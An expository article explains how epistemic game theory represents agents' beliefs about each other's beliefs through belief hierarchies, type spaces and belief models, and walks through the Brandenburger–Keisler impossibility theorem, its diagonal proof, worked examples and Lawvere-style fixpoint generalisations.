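# Limits on Representing Other Agents' Beliefs: Belief Hierarchies, Type Spaces and Belief Languages

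## How are one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs represented?

Epistemic game theory studies what the participants in a game believe about their situation and about one another, and how those beliefs affect what they do. Its basic difficulty is that beliefs can be about other beliefs. A firm that sets a price has to guess what its rival will charge, which depends in turn on what the rival expects of the firm, so each needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. Economists and logicians have built several kinds of mathematical model to represent such beliefs, and have proved that some kinds cannot represent them all. The best-known of these negative results comes from *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), in which the game theorist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler proved that every model of a certain simple kind leaves out some belief that can be stated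 in the model's own language.

### Belief hierarchies

Suppose Ann and Bob are each unsure whether it will rain tomorrow. Ann's first-order belief is the probability she gives to rain. Her second-order belief is about the rain and Bob's probability for rain. Her third-order belief also covers what Bob believes about her probability for rain. The order of a belief is the number of nested beliefs in it, so "Ann believes that Bob believes it will rain" is second-order. Ann's belief hierarchy is the sequence of her beliefs of every order.

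The economist John Harsanyi blamed players' expectations about each other's expectations for slow progress in the study of games whose players do not fully know the rules or each other's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) described two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other knows about its own. Each firm's best price depends on its whole sequence of such expectations, which Harsanyi called an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations". The number of expectations grows with the number of players, since each of *n* players has *n* − 1 first-order expectations to form and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones.

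Length is only half of the trouble, because the beliefs also grow more complicated with each order. Write S for the set of possible worlds, here rain and dry, and Δ(S) for the set of all probability distributions over S. A first-order belief is a member of Δ(S), which for two worlds is just a number between 0 and 1. There are already infinitely many of those, and a second-order belief has to spread probability over all of them. In general, set

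X₀ = S, and Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁) for each k ≥ 1.

A belief of order k is a probability distribution over Xₖ₋₁, the possible combinations of a state of the world and the other agent's lower-order beliefs.

Harsanyi's second-order expectations were distributions over the other player's first-order expectations alone, which later theorists found insufficient. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, show why with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and both want to match. Player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose either side, and equally likely to expect heads or tails from player 1. These two facts don't determine whether player 1 thinks player 2 is rational. Player 1 may think that player 2 always picks the side player 2 expects from player 1, which is rational, or always picks the opposite side, which is not. Only a joint distribution over player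 2's choices and beliefs distinguishes the two cases.

Ann's second-order belief is a joint distribution that already includes a probability for rain, which should agree with her first-order belief. A hierarchy is coherent if each belief agrees in this way with the belief one order below. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Siniscalchi, 2007) treats coherence as part of having beliefs at all, since an agent with several different probabilities for rain would have no settled one to act on.

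### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi avoided the regress by listing types of agent instead of beliefs. In his 1967 paper, a firm's type determines its costs, finances and information about its rival. Each firm knows its own type but is unsure of the other's. Later theorists simplified the idea so that a type specifies only a probability distribution over states of the world and the other agent's types. A type space is a set of such types for each agent.

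Ann's types refer to Bob's, and Bob's refer back to Ann's. This apparent circularity is harmless because the types are only labels, and a finite table can hold all the cross-references. In the following table for the weather, each agent has two types, and each row gives one type's distribution.

| Type | Rain, other agent's first type | Rain, other agent's second type | Dry, other agent's first type | Dry, other agent's second type |
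|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, a1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ann, a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, b1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bob, b2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Ann is of type a1, her first-order belief is that rain has a probability of 0.8, which is the sum of the entries in the two rain columns of her row. The same sum is 0 for a2, 0.9 for b1 and 0 for b2.

Ann's second-order belief comes from the row for a1, with each label for Bob's type replaced by the probability that type gives to rain. She gives 0.8 to "it rains, and Bob gives rain 0.9", and 0.2 to "it stays dry, and Bob gives rain 0". On average she expects Bob's probability to be 0.72, but this figure leaves out most of the content of her belief. If she were certain that Bob's probability was exactly 0.72, the average would be the same but her belief would be quite different. The average also omits that Ann takes Bob to be a good forecaster, who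 thinks rain likely exactly when it is coming.

To find Ann's third-order belief, we first apply the same procedure to Bob's types. A Bob of type b1 gives 0.9 to "it rains, and Ann gives rain 0.8" and 0.1 to "it stays dry, and Ann gives rain 0". A Bob of type b2 is certain that it will stay dry and that Ann is certain of this too. We then replace the labels b1 and b2 in Ann's row with these two beliefs. She gives 0.8 to rain combined with the first belief and 0.2 to dry weather combined with the second. So Ann gives probability 0.8 to Bob's believing with probability 0.9 that she gives rain probability 0.8.

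The same procedure gives beliefs of every higher order. We get a type's belief of order k + 1 by replacing each of the other agent's types in its row with that other type's beliefs up to order k. Six non-zero numbers thus determine an infinite sequence of beliefs for each of the four types, and every resulting hierarchy is coherent.

In most of the 1967 paper, Harsanyi also required that all the types' probabilities come from a single joint distribution known to both players. The weather table does not meet this condition. If Bob is type b1, he assigns probability 0.1 to Ann being type a2, so any joint distribution in which b1 can occur must give the pair a2 and b1 a positive probability. But if Ann is type a2, she is certain that Bob is type b2, which would require that pair to have probability zero. Type spaces in the later sense don't have to meet this condition, so the table is still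 a valid type space.

Dekel and Siniscalchi insist that types of this kind are a modelling device and that only the hierarchies are real, in the sense that one could in principle elicit them by offering people bets. If we give Bob a third type, b3, with the same row as b2, the table gains a label but no new hierarchy. Dekel and Siniscalchi call such duplicate types redundant.

### Holding every belief

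A small table is convenient, but it strongly restricts what Ann and Bob can believe. No type of Bob in the example gives rain a probability of 0.5, and no type of Ann considers it possible that he does. Guarino (2022), in *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events*, warns that small type structures restrict an analysis by ruling out beliefs that nobody decided to exclude. A structure with room for every belief would avoid this problem, and theorists have three different tests for whether a structure has that room.

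A type structure is *complete* if every probability distribution over the world and the other agent's types belongs to some type. One can check this using only the structure itself. The weather table is not complete, and De Vito (2023) points out in *Complete conditional type structures* that no finite table is complete if the world has more than one possible state. The probability of rain can take any value from 0 to 1, and a finite table can include only finitely many of these values.

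*Universal* often refers to the hierarchies themselves. Siniscalchi's universal type space has one type for each coherent hierarchy in which the agent is also certain that the other agent is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A structure is *terminal* if every other structure of the same kind can be mapped into it with all beliefs preserved. Brandenburger and Keisler add that there must be only one such map. The weather table would map into a terminal structure by sending a1 to a type with the same beliefs at every order.

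The terminology is not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses "universal" for the mapping property, so a universal model is a single model that contains all the others. Guarino reserves the word for structures that are complete, terminal and free of redundant types. De Vito uses "terminal" for structures that represent every hierarchy.

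The three tests agree under the conditions Dekel and Siniscalchi require, which are that the sets of types are compact (roughly, a sequence of types cannot close in on a gap where a type is missing) and that beliefs are continuous, so that neighbouring types have similar beliefs. Without such conditions, the tests can disagree. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, showed that a complete type structure need not represent every hierarchy, although completeness seems at first to guarantee it. De Vito notes that a structure can represent every hierarchy even when some other structure has no belief-preserving map into it.

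### Belief models: believing and assuming

Brandenburger and Keisler's 2006 theorem does not require probabilities. In their belief models, an agent either considers something possible or rules it out. A model has a set of states for Ann and a set of states for Bob, and for each state of one agent, it specifies which of the other's states that agent considers possible. The theorem assumes two mild conditions. In every state, an agent considers at least one of the other's states possible, and each agent has at least one state in which they rule something out. The models omit agents' beliefs about themselves, but adding them would not affect the theorem.

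Two relations between Ann's states and statements about Bob represent her beliefs about him. Let P(x) be the set of Bob's states that Ann considers possible in her state x, and let Y be the set of Bob's states where a given statement is true. In state x, Ann *believes* the statement if P(x) ⊆ Y, meaning that it is true in every state of Bob she considers possible. She *assumes* the statement if P(x) = Y, meaning that the states she considers possible are exactly the ones where it is true.

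Suppose that Bob has three states. In y1 he carries an umbrella and wears a raincoat, in y2 he carries an umbrella but wears no raincoat, and in y3 he has neither. Compare two states of Ann on the statement "Bob carries an umbrella":

- x1 considers only y1 possible. It believes the statement but does not assume it.
- x2 considers y1 and y2 possible, and nothing else. It believes the statement and assumes it.

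In state x1, Ann assumes the more specific statement that Bob has both an umbrella and a raincoat. Assuming something is stronger than believing it here, although in everyday English it is usually weaker. An assumption is the agent's strongest belief, the one from which all its other beliefs follow. At x1, Ann believes everything that is true at y1, which amounts to four different sets of Bob's states, but she assumes only one of them. An agent that believes a statement also believes every weaker one, but the same is not true of assumption. The two notions differ in every belief model, because there is always a state in which Ann rules out some of Bob's states. In that state, she believes the trivial statement, which is true in all of Bob's states, but does not assume it.

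### Belief languages

An agent can assume only what it can think about, and its belief language is the set of statements about the other agent that it can entertain. Brandenburger and Keisler take these statements from first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "for some", together with names for the relations in the model. Some of those relations record which of the other agent's states an agent considers possible in each of its own states, so the language can describe beliefs as well as facts such as whether Ann carries an umbrella. "Bob believes that Ann carries an umbrella" becomes "for every state x of Ann, if Bob considers x possible in his state, then Ann carries an umbrella in x". "Bob assumes that Ann carries an umbrella" becomes "for every state x of Ann, Bob considers x possible in his state if and only if Ann carries an umbrella in x". Both are statements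 about Bob, so Ann can have beliefs about them, and the language can express higher orders of belief in the same way.

A belief model is complete for a language if every statement of the language that is true in some state of one agent is assumed in some state of the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness of formal systems, the subject of Gödel's theorems.) The requirement gets harder to meet as the language grows. Suppose that Ann has only the states x1 and x2, and that her language consists of "Bob carries an umbrella" and "Bob carries no umbrella". The second statement is true at y3, but Ann assumes it in neither of her states. This gap is called a hole, and adding a third state in which Ann considers only y3 possible fills it. Now suppose that her language also covers raincoats and can combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". Its statements can then pick out each of the seven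 non-empty sets of Bob's states, and Ann needs at least seven states to assume them all. Bob must likewise be able to assume every statement about Ann that is true in one of her states, and each state added for her may give him more statements to assume.

Whether complete models exist therefore depends on which language the agents are given. The analyst describes the agents' beliefs in a language such as first-order logic, and game theorists have long disagreed about whether such tools belong to the analyst alone or are in some sense available to the players. Brandenburger and Keisler argue that the players should have them too, unless there is a reason to privilege the analyst. An economist who can reason about Ann and Bob in first-order logic has no obvious reason to suppose that Ann cannot reason about Bob in the same way. But if Ann and Bob can both reason about each other in first-order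 logic, no belief model is complete.

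## Why must every belief model leave out a belief that its own language can state?

### A puzzle about Bob's assumption

Brandenburger and Keisler introduce their theorem with a puzzle in ordinary words. Suppose that the following is true:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Bob's assumption is his strongest belief, so he has only one assumption. Ann believes that Bob assumes the sentence "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Does Ann in fact believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

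If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, the sentence is true. Ann thinks that this sentence is Bob's assumption, so from her point of view his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong, which is a contradiction.

If she does not, the sentence is false. From Ann's point of view, Bob's assumption is then wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong, which is also a contradiction.

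Ann therefore cannot have this belief about Bob. A model that contained every belief would have to include it, which suggests that no such model exists.

The puzzle depends on the word "assumes". Brandenburger's earlier version, in *The Power of Paradox* (2001), used only "believes", and he admitted that the argument was "a bit slippery". In that version, Ann thinks Bob believes that she takes him to have some false belief about her. But Bob has many beliefs about Ann. Even if this one is true, Ann can consistently think that another is false, so answering "yes" no longer leads to a contradiction. The 2006 version avoids this problem because Bob has only one assumption, which is either right or wrong.

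### Counting beliefs

Brandenburger published a simpler impossibility result in 2003, which Brandenburger and Keisler restate with a short proof. The proof only requires counting the beliefs a model can hold. Suppose each agent's language has a statement for every set of the other agent's states. Ann assumes only one set of Bob's states in each of her own, so if Bob has three states, she needs seven to assume every non-empty set of them, as in the umbrella example. Bob then needs 127 states to assume every non-empty set of Ann's seven, and Ann's seven are far too few to do the same for Bob's 127.

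Infinitely many states don't help, because every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members (Cantor's theorem). Suppose each member of a set labeled one subset, with no subset left over. Consider the members that do not belong to the subset they label. They form a subset too, so some member must label it. But that member belongs to the subset if and only if it does not, which is impossible.

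Take any belief model, and suppose that Bob has at least as many states as Ann. (If he has fewer, we exchange their names.) Bob must have at least two states, since otherwise each agent would have only one and neither could rule anything out. By Cantor's theorem, there are more non-empty sets of Bob's states than states of Bob, and so more than states of Ann. Among these sets, there is at least one that Ann never assumes. Tohmé's *On the relationship between awareness and completeness in possibility models* builds on this result and proves that a model is incomplete if and only if it involves unawareness of some non-empty event.

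The counting result is weaker than the 2006 theorem because it requires a language that can name every set of states. First-order logic usually cannot do this in an infinite model, because a language with at most countably many basic symbols has only countably many statements, while an infinite set has uncountably many subsets. The language then cannot name most sets of Bob's states, so completeness does not require Ann to assume them. If Ann has infinitely many states, she has enough for every statement about Bob. Brandenburger and Keisler show that complete models exist when the language cannot describe what the agents consider possible. Counting statements therefore cannot settle whether a model can be complete for its whole first-order language, which does describe the agents' beliefs. The 2006 proof instead uses the content of a few particular statements.

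### The diagonal formula

A belief model has a non-empty set of states for each agent and two relations, Pa and Pb. Pa(x, y) means that in state x, Ann considers Bob's state y possible, and Pb(y, x) means that in state y, Bob considers Ann's state x possible. The two conditions on belief models mean that both relations are *serial* (in every state, an agent considers some state of the other agent possible) and *proper* (each relation is false for at least one pair of states). A model may also contain any number of further relations, such as one for who carries an umbrella.

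To state the puzzle in this setting, we need a formula for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". In state y, Bob assumes that Ann is in one of the states he considers possible. He is wrong if her actual state is not among them. So Ann, in state x, believes that Bob's assumption is wrong if every state of Bob that she considers possible rules out x. This is the diagonal formula:

D(x): for all y, if Pa(x, y) then not Pb(y, x).

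D is false at x if Bob has a state y such that y is considered possible at x and x is considered possible at y. If there is no such y, D is true at x.

The formula no longer contains the word "wrong" and refers only to the two relations. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore liken the verbal puzzle to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and the formal version to Russell's paradox. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. D is a two-person version of "not a member of itself". Ann's states are related only to Bob's, so a path from x back to x must pass through one of Bob's states.

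The formal counterpart of the puzzle is "Ann believes that Bob assumes D". It is true at x if

for all y, if Pa(x, y), then for all x′: Pb(y, x′) if and only if D(x′).

In other words, in every state of Bob that Ann considers possible at x, Bob must consider possible exactly those states of Ann where D is true. No state of Ann in any belief model satisfies this condition. To prove this, suppose that some state x₀ does.

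*Suppose D is true at x₀.* Since Pa is serial, some state y₀ of Bob is possible at x₀. Because D is true at x₀, x₀ is not possible at y₀. But every state where D is true is possible at y₀, including x₀, which is a contradiction.

*If D is false at x₀*, then there is a state y₀ such that x₀ and y₀ consider each other possible. But D is true at every state y₀ considers possible, including x₀, which is also a contradiction.

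The proof has the same two cases as the verbal puzzle, but it is cleaner because it uses only Ann's beliefs about Bob and Bob's beliefs about Ann. The verbal argument also needs a step from what Ann believes to what she thinks she believes.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, combine both cases into one equivalence. Let p be any statement about Ann, and suppose that in state x₀ she believes that Bob assumes p. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers possible exactly the states where p is true. So p is true at x₀ if and only if x₀ belongs to a mutual pair. This is harmless for most statements, but D is true at x₀ if and only if x₀ does *not* belong to a mutual pair. If we choose D as p, then D is true at x₀ if and only if it is false there.

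"Bob assumes D" can still be true, since Bob may be in a state that assumes D, but Ann can't believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed a simpler statement of this kind, "It is raining but I don't believe it", which can be true of a person who can't sensibly believe it. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, finds that the two statements are unbelievable for different reasons. Moore's sentence is unbelievable only for agents who have consistent beliefs and positive introspection, which means that whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it.

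Yamada shows this with a model of one agent and two states, one dry and one rainy. In each state, the agent considers only the other state possible. In the rainy state, the agent therefore does not believe that it is raining. The agent in the dry state considers only that state possible, and so believes Moore's sentence. Ann, however, cannot believe "Bob assumes D" even if she lacks introspection. This result requires only that her beliefs are consistent, which in a belief model means that she considers at least one state of Bob possible.

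### Where the hole must be

This argument does not yet prove that every model has a hole. A statement must be true in some state to count as a hole, and "Bob assumes D" may be true in none of Bob's states. Then no state of Bob assumes D, so D is itself a hole if it is true in some state of Ann. To cover the case where D is false in all of Ann's states, Brandenburger and Keisler add some simpler statements to the list of possible holes.

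Write R for "Bob rules out nothing". R is true in a state of Bob if that state considers all of Ann's states possible. Some holes are worse than others. At a *big hole*, no state of the other agent even believes the statement. Every belief model has at least one of the following holes:

| Statement | Agent with the missing belief | Kind of hole |
|---|---|---|
| The trivial statement, true in all of the other agent's states | Ann or Bob | Hole |
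| R (Bob rules out nothing) | Ann | Big hole |
| Ann believes R | Bob | Big hole |
| Bob believes that Ann believes R | Ann | Big hole |
| D | Bob | Hole |
| Bob assumes D | Ann | Big hole |

The proof goes down the table from the top, supposing at each row that there is no hole. Each supposition makes the next statement true in some state, until the last row, where a hole is unavoidable.

1. Suppose that there is no hole at the trivial statement for either agent. Then Ann has a state x₁ that considers all of Bob's states possible, and Bob has a state that considers all of Ann's possible. R is true in that state of Bob.
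2. Suppose that there is no big hole at R. Then some state of Ann believes R, so "Ann believes R" is true there.
3. Suppose that there is no big hole at "Ann believes R". Then some state of Bob believes it, so "Bob believes that Ann believes R" is true there.
4. Suppose that there is no big hole at "Bob believes that Ann believes R". Then some state of Ann believes it. Call this state x₂. As shown below, D is true at x₂.
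5. Suppose that there is no hole at D. Then some state of Bob assumes D, so "Bob assumes D" is true there.
6. No state of Ann can believe "Bob assumes D", so there is a big hole at this statement.

It remains to show that D is true at x₂. Suppose that it is false. Then Bob has a state y₂ such that x₂ and y₂ consider each other possible. We can now go back and forth between the two:

- In x₂, Ann believes "Bob believes that Ann believes R". She considers y₂ possible, so this statement is true at y₂.
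- In y₂, Bob therefore believes that Ann believes R. He considers x₂ possible, so Ann does believe R at x₂.
- Since Ann believes R at x₂ and considers y₂ possible, R is true at y₂. Bob therefore considers all of Ann's states possible there.
- In y₂, Bob believes that Ann believes R, and he considers all of her states possible. So Ann believes R in every one of her states, including x₁.
- In x₁, Ann considers all of Bob's states possible. R is therefore true in all of them, and Bob never rules anything out.

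The last line contradicts the condition that Pb is proper, so D must be true at x₂.

All the statements in the table are formulas of first-order logic, so no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. This is Brandenburger and Keisler's main theorem. Nor is any model complete for a language that has only part of first-order logic, if that part includes these statements. The result holds for models of any size, and adding further relations doesn't change it, since the statements use only Pa and Pb.

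### A model with four states

In a small model we can find the hole by hand. Give Ann the states a1 and a2, and Bob the states b1 and b2:

| State | States of the other agent it considers possible |
|---|---|
| a1 | b1 |
| a2 | b1, b2 |
| b1 | a1 |
| b2 | a1, a2 |

The model has no hole at the trivial statement, since Ann rules out nothing in a2 and Bob rules out nothing in b2. R, the statement that Bob rules out nothing, is true at b2 and false at b1. To believe R, Ann would have to consider only b2 possible, but she considers only b1 possible in a1 and both possible in a2. She therefore believes R in neither state, so the model has a big hole at R.

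The paradoxical statements are not involved here. In state a1 Ann considers b1 possible, and in b1 Bob considers a1 possible. The same holds for a2 and b2, so D is false in both of Ann's states. Bob does not assume D in any of his states either, because to assume D he would have to consider none of Ann's states possible.

We can fill the hole by giving Ann a new state a3 that considers only b2 possible. We also let b2 consider a3 possible, so that Bob still has a state that rules out nothing. Now "Ann believes R" is true at a3, but neither state of Bob believes it, so there is a big hole at this statement instead. A new state b3 that considers only a3 possible fills that hole, and opens another at "Bob believes that Ann believes R". If we continue in this way, and let a2 and b2 consider every new state possible, we reach a model with four states for each agent:

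| Statement | Where it is true | State that assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| R | b2 | a3 |
| Ann believes R | a3 | b3 |
| Bob believes that Ann believes R | b3 | a4 |
| D | a4 | b4 |
| Bob assumes D | b4 | None |

D is true at a4 because the only state considered possible there is b3, where Bob considers only a3 possible. At b4, Bob considers only a4 possible, so he assumes D. The only remaining hole in the table is at "Bob assumes D".

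Suppose we try to fill this one too by adding a state a5 that considers only b4 possible. We have to decide whether b4 also considers a5 possible. If it does not, a5 has no mutual partner, so D is true at both a4 and a5. But b4 considers only a4 possible, so it no longer assumes D. If b4 does consider a5 possible, the two form a mutual pair and D is false at a5. D is then true only at a4, but b4 considers both a4 and a5 possible, so again it does not assume D. Either way, adding a5 changes where D is true or what Bob assumes, so a5 does not believe that Bob assumes D.

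Brandenburger and Keisler show with another example that "Bob assumes D" cannot be dropped from the list. In the smallest version, Ann has three states and Bob has seven, one for each non-empty set of Ann's states, so Bob can assume every possible statement about Ann, in any language. Ann can assume all the other statements about Bob on the list, but she cannot believe that he assumes D.

### The scope of the theorem

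The theorem guarantees at least one hole in every belief model, but its location depends on the model. Of the statements on the list, only "Bob assumes D" is impossible for Ann to believe in every model. In the model with eight states, she can believe each of the others. An analyst who finds that Ann cannot believe R, as in the model with four states, can therefore add that belief, but the new model will have a hole somewhere else.

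The theorem still allows agents to believe most statements about each other. A hole only means that no state has the statement as its strongest belief. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which each agent can believe every possible statement about the other, whatever the language. For example, suppose a1 and b1 consider only each other possible, and a2 and b2 do the same. At a1, Ann believes every statement about Bob that is true at b1, and at a2 she believes every statement that is true at b2. Bob's beliefs about Ann work in the same way. This model still has a hole at the trivial statement, which rules out nothing, because neither agent has a state of complete uncertainty about the other. "Bob assumes D" is not a hole, because it is true in neither of Bob's states and so is not a possible statement.

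Belief models leave out probabilities, so the theorem also does not apply directly to probabilistic beliefs. Game theorists have constructed complete type structures for several kinds of probabilistic belief, and Friedenberg and Keisler describe completeness as a routine assumption in modern work on how players reason about each other's strategies. These constructions don't contradict the theorem. Brandenburger argues that the players in them must implicitly have a language less expressive than first-order logic, one that cannot express the paradoxical combination of beliefs.

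## Which ingredients of the proof produce the contradiction?

Brandenburger and Keisler's proof uses two agents, each of whom must be able to assume every possible statement about the other, and a formula that contains "not". Removing these ingredients one at a time shows that some are essential and others can be weakened or replaced.

### Believing instead of assuming

Suppose the agents only have to believe each possible statement. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model *weakly complete* if, for every non-empty set of one agent's states, the other agent has a state in which it believes that set. The small example we saw earlier, in which a1 and b1 consider only each other possible and so do a2 and b2, is weakly complete. Weakly complete models also exist for agents who are playing a game. Each state then consists of a strategy and a type, and only the type determines what the agent considers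 possible.

To build such a model, give Ann and Bob the same infinite number of types, at least as large as the number of strategies either of them has. Bob then has as many states as Ann has types, because combining an infinite set of types with a set of strategies that is no larger does not increase its size. We can therefore pair each of Ann's types with a different state of Bob, leaving none out, and let each type consider only that state possible. For any non-empty set of Bob's states, a type paired with a member of the set believes that Bob's state is in the set. We do the same for Bob's types and Ann's states.

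The puzzle does not arise in this model because Bob never assumes D, the diagonal formula. In each of his states, Bob considers only one state of Ann possible. He could therefore assume D only if D were true at exactly one state of Ann, x, and he had a state y in which he considers only x possible. But there is some state in which Ann considers only y possible. If that state is x, then Ann at x and Bob at y consider each other's states possible, so D is false at x. If it is another state, D is true there too, because Bob at y considers only x possible, so x is not the only state at which D is true. The model avoids the puzzle by making every type certain of the other agent's exact state.

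"Assumes" also appears in statements such as "Bob assumes D", so we could keep the original definition of completeness and remove the word from the agents' language instead. Brandenburger and Keisler considered this in a modal version of their theorem, where "believes" and "assumes" are operators that apply to statements. (The assumption operator is closely related to the "only knowing" operator in AI.) They proved that removing "believes" does not help, since every model still has a hole at some statement built with "assumes" alone. They left open whether a model can be complete for the statements built from D without the assumption operator. Neither Abramsky and Zvesper nor Yamada returns to this problem.

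The earlier model with four states is complete for the language without "assumes", but only because that language can express almost nothing about the model. D is false in all four states, so no statement in the language distinguishes a1 from a2, or b1 from b2. The only possible statement about either agent is the trivial one, which Ann assumes in a2 and Bob assumes in b2.

If D is true in some state of Ann, removing "assumes" from the language no longer helps. Suppose the model has no hole at D, so Bob has a state y in which he assumes D. Suppose it also has no hole at "Bob believes D", so Ann has a state x in which she assumes that statement. "Bob believes D" is true at y, so Ann considers y possible in x.

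- If D is true at x, Bob considers x possible in y, because y assumes D. So x and y consider each other possible, and D is false at x.
- If D is false at x, then x and some state y′ of Bob consider each other possible. At x, Ann believes that Bob believes D, so he does believe it at y′. Since he considers x possible there, D is true at x.

Both cases are contradictory, so there must be a hole at D or at "Bob believes D". Neither statement contains the word "assumes". The agents' language needs that word only to guarantee that D is true somewhere. Brandenburger and Keisler's proof guarantees this with the statement that Bob rules out nothing. The rest of the contradiction comes from the requirement that agents be able to *assume* statements.

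### Completeness for one agent only

The contradiction also disappears if only one agent has to be complete. As in the earlier example with three states and seven, we can give Ann one state for each non-empty set of Bob's states, so that she can assume every possible statement about him. Brandenburger and Keisler call such a model *semi-complete*. The theorem still applies, so Bob must fail to assume at least one of these statements from the proof's list of holes: the trivial statement, "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing", or D.

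If Bob has infinitely many states, this construction gives Ann uncountably many. Countably many are enough if she only has to assume statements of first-order logic and the agents have at most countably many strategies. For each statement about Bob, the requirement "if this is true in some state of Bob, some state of Ann assumes it" is itself a first-order sentence. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, an uncountable model with a countable vocabulary contains a countable one in which the same first-order sentences are true, so the countable model also meets these requirements.

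Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that the problem inherently involves more than one player. Ann can have a complete set of beliefs about Bob, and Bob about Ann, but not both at once.

### Negation as an operator without a fixpoint

Abramsky and Zvesper separate the role of "not" from the rest of the argument. Let q(x) be the statement that x belongs to a mutual pair:

q(x): for some y, Pa(x, y) and Pb(y, x).

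D is the negation of q. The Basic Lemma is the equivalence from the previous section. If, in state x₀, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes p, then p(x₀) is true if and only if q(x₀) is.

Now let O be any operation that turns one statement into another, such as putting "not" in front of it. Choose p(x) to be O(q(x)), and suppose that in some state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes this p. The lemma then gives

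q(x₀) if and only if O(q(x₀)).

In other words, q(x₀) is a *fixpoint* of O, a statement that O leaves equivalent to itself. This is Abramsky and Zvesper's fixpoint lemma, and it contains no contradiction yet. If statements are either true or false, there are only four operations to consider:

| Operation | Fixpoints |
|---|---|
| Leave the truth value unchanged | True and false |
| Always give "true" | True |
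| Always give "false" | False |
| Negation | None |

Negation is the only one without a fixpoint. If O is negation, p is D, and the state x₀ cannot exist.

The definition of q uses only "and" and "for some", and the Basic Lemma needs no other logical resources, so negation enters only when we choose O. Intuitionistic logic, which rejects some classical proofs by contradiction, does not avoid the problem, because no statement is equivalent to its own negation there either. Paraconsistent logics tolerate some contradictions, so a statement and its negation can each be both true and false. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox* (Baskent, 2015) gives models that solve the puzzle in this kind of logic. We can also avoid the contradiction in ordinary logic by leaving "not" out of the agents' language, because the remaining operations then have fixpoints, as Abramsky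 and Zvesper point out.

### From two agents to one

The mathematician F. William Lawvere proved a similar fixpoint lemma in 1969, for a single set instead of two agents. To reduce the puzzle to it, Abramsky and Zvesper combine Ann's and Bob's relations into one. Define

C(x, x′): for some y, Pa(x, y) and Pb(y, x′).

So C(x, x′) is true if, in state x, Ann thinks Bob might consider x′ possible. Bob's states now appear only in the definition of C, and q(x) is C(x, x).

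We can calculate C for the earlier eight-state model. There, Ann considers only b1 possible in a1, only b2 in a3, only b3 in a4, and all of Bob's states in a2. Bob considers only a1 possible in b1, only a3 in b3, only a4 in b4, and all of Ann's states in b2. Each row below lists the values of C for one state x.

| x | x′ = a1 | x′ = a2 | x′ = a3 | x′ = a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | **yes** | no | no | no |
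| a2 | yes | **yes** | yes | yes |
| a3 | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
| a4 | no | no | yes | **no** |

The diagonal, in bold, is yes, yes, yes, no. Reversing each entry gives no, no, no, yes, which matches where D is true, since D is true only at a4. If in some state Ann believed that Bob assumes D, every state of Bob she considered possible would lead to exactly the states where D is true, so her row would be the reversed diagonal. But each row differs from the reversed diagonal in its own diagonal entry, so no row can match it.

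Lawvere's lemma generalises this table. Let X be a set whose members label the rows and columns, and let g(x, y) be the entry in row x and column y. The entries can come from any set V of values. Suppose that every possible row of values appears somewhere in the table. Then every function α from V to V has a fixpoint. To prove this, apply α to the diagonal to get a new row, p(y) = α(g(y, y)). By assumption, p is the row of some x, so g(x, y) = p(y) for every y. In column x we get

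p(x) = α(g(x, x)) = α(p(x)),

so p(x) is a fixpoint of α.

If V contains only "yes" and "no", and α swaps them, then α has no fixpoint, so some row must be missing. Each row corresponds to a subset of X, so X has more subsets than members, which is Cantor's theorem. If X is a universe of sets and g(x, y) means that y is a member of x, the missing row is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, as in Russell's paradox. Lawvere also derived Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from the lemma.

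The reduction explains why the puzzle has the form "Ann *believes* that Bob *assumes*". For the combined relation to contain every row, Bob must be able to assume each statement, but Ann only has to believe that he does. Abramsky and Zvesper prove that nothing weaker than belief would be enough in general. Suppose that Ann cannot believe some possible statement p about Bob. We can then add Carol, who has two states, so that Bob considers only her first state possible when p is true and only her second when p is false. Bob can assume that Carol is in her first state, but Ann cannot believe that he does, because she would have to believe p.

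### Longer and shorter chains

The same method works for any number of agents. With three, the impossible belief is

> Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes D₃,

where D₃ is true at a state of Ann if no chain of possibilities leads from it to a state of Bob, then to a state of Carol, and back to the same state of Ann. Informally, D₃ means that Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol's assumption about Ann is wrong. Combining the three relations gives a single table for Ann's states, and the diagonal argument applies as before. Abramsky and Zvesper prove this for chains of any length, and Yamada gives a direct proof with the same two cases as the original puzzle. Only the last agent has to assume anything, but the chain must return to the agent who started it. No link can be empty either, so Ann must consider some state of Bob possible and believe that he considers some state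 of Carol possible.

If the chain has only one agent, "believes" disappears and only Lawvere's lemma remains. An agent with beliefs about its own states cannot assume the statement "I rule out the state I am actually in".

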